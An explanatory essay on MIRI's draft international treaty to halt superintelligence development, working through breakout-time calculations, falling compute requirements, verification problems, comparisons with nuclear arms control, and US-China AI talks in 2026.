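*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty by researchers at MIRI. It would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt that could last decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates for gpt-oss-120b, a modest model from 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors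 on site. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities.

Scher and colleagues define breakout time as the time between when a group starts trying to create a superintelligence and when it succeeds. Nobody can calculate that, because nobody knows how much training it would take. But one can calculate how long a state would need for a training run of a given size after deciding to break the agreement:

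time = operations needed / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)

Suppose a state has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it uses 40% of their capacity. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, which is between Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4, would take about 29 days. The same chips would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours.

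The time also shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to the example.

| Years of better methods | Operations needed | Time with 100,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 100,000 |
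| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10 days | 33,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 days | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 26 hours | 3,700 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 9 hours | 1,200 |

A fixed cap therefore provides less time each year. After a little over four years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce what takes 10²⁶ today, and the limit would no longer prevent it. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in about two years, so by then even a cluster too small to need registering could eventually produce the same result.

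The last column shows that detection could also become harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000. After about four years in this example, a violator could use a data center between those sizes, which agencies might not find.

Nothing like this happened with uranium. Iran's centrifuges improved, but the work of enriching one bomb's worth of natural uranium stayed the same.

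Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips to keep the cap meaningful. They dislike banning research but think the agreement would fail without it. Progress can also come in jumps, which leave no time to adjust the limits. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance would cut the 29 days in the example to four.

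*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban. Scher and colleagues propose interviews, whistleblower protection and monitoring of where researchers work. They count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, with perhaps a few hundred critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could keep track of a group that small, but they would be looking for ideas, which are easier to hide than centrifuges.

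Governments could make breakout time much longer by destroying the existing chips and closing the factories, since a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues reject this option because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on monitoring instead. But their draft lets the United States and China cap yearly chip production, so that no country can build up a large stock and then withdraw.

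If members keep the chips, they will have little warning of a breakout. Under the draft agreement, the chips would be gathered in declared facilities, partly so that other members could disable them if one broke the rules. The agreement would therefore still depend on the threat of sabotage, but it would also set a written limit and have inspectors report violations.

### Where AI differs from uranium

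Delay is easier for AI than for nuclear weapons in some ways because the production of AI's physical inputs is unusually concentrated. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. By contrast, Kemp found that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Outsiders can restrict chips more easily than centrifuges for now, though China is building its own supply chain. Restrictions on chips also become less effective as each chip accomplishes more.

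A data center with 100,000 advanced chips is also easy to find because of its size and electricity demand, whereas a centrifuge plant is easy to hide. However, knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are being used for. Inspectors can measure the uranium at a declared enrichment plant, but the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines ways to tell whether known chips are running a large training run. One clue Scher and colleagues mention is that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than ordinary use does, so inspectors could insist on slow cables. Dangerous training is easier to delay than uranium enrichment as long as it needs huge sites, and harder once it no longer does.

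AI development has no clear endpoint, which makes it harder to delay. The significant quantity is a convention, but it is based on the physics of a bomb, and everyone can calculate how far a state is from it. Governments are worried about what an AI model can do. A limit on training operations is only a proxy for that, and developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before they train it. Scher and colleagues therefore set their limit low. A low limit leaves more room for error but also forbids more useful work, so it is harder to negotiate.

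Civilian use makes arms control harder for both nuclear technology and AI, but much more so for AI. In their chapter in the 2025 collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's other military forces. To check a general-purpose AI model, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which would expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI" and instead want leading states and companies to agree on standards, such as separate hardware, that make military AI systems recognizable.

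Scher and colleagues would require members to show inspectors all the code and data for any training run above 10²² operations, the kind of disclosure Vaynman and Volpe think governments will refuse. They try to soften this requirement by keeping the data on site and allowing lighter inspections at sensitive facilities. But they mainly assume that both governments will come to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other's inspectors, which they admit was not the case in 2025.

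Delay is more fragile for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI models can be copied. A state has to produce new fissile material for every bomb, but anyone who obtains the files of a finished model can run it. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models trained above their limit by mid-2025. Anyone could already download many of these, and the draft includes no measures to stop people from using them. A rival that can't train a dangerous model might still steal one, so a government that wants to delay others also has to guard the models its own companies build.

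Unlike enriched uranium, AI can also speed up its own development. The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could advance the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then. Once they can do much of the research, running them on chips reserved for permitted uses could also shorten breakout time. Scher and colleagues say an agreement would then have to control what models do as well as how developers train them, which would be much harder to verify. A delay is therefore easier to enforce if it is imposed before that point.

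### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have announced nothing resembling these limits. President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, held three summits in 2026. The AI talks at the first, in Beijing in May, produced no signed agreement, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue by September, even though Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

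At the summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which could complicate any future attempt to ban superintelligence in the narrower sense.

At the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen,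 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The safety channel could be useful if an AI project failed mysteriously and one government suspected the other, since a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. The understanding on military decisions is closer to what Vaynman and Volpe recommend than to MIRI's draft, because it concerns how armed forces use AI rather than how developers train it. Nothing announced so far would count chips, limit training or admit inspectors, so neither country yet has an agreement to break out of.

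The United States tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so the United States would have to give up most of those controls. It could still veto sales of the machines that make the chips. It would be trading a delay it can impose alone for one that also binds American companies and depends on China's cooperation.
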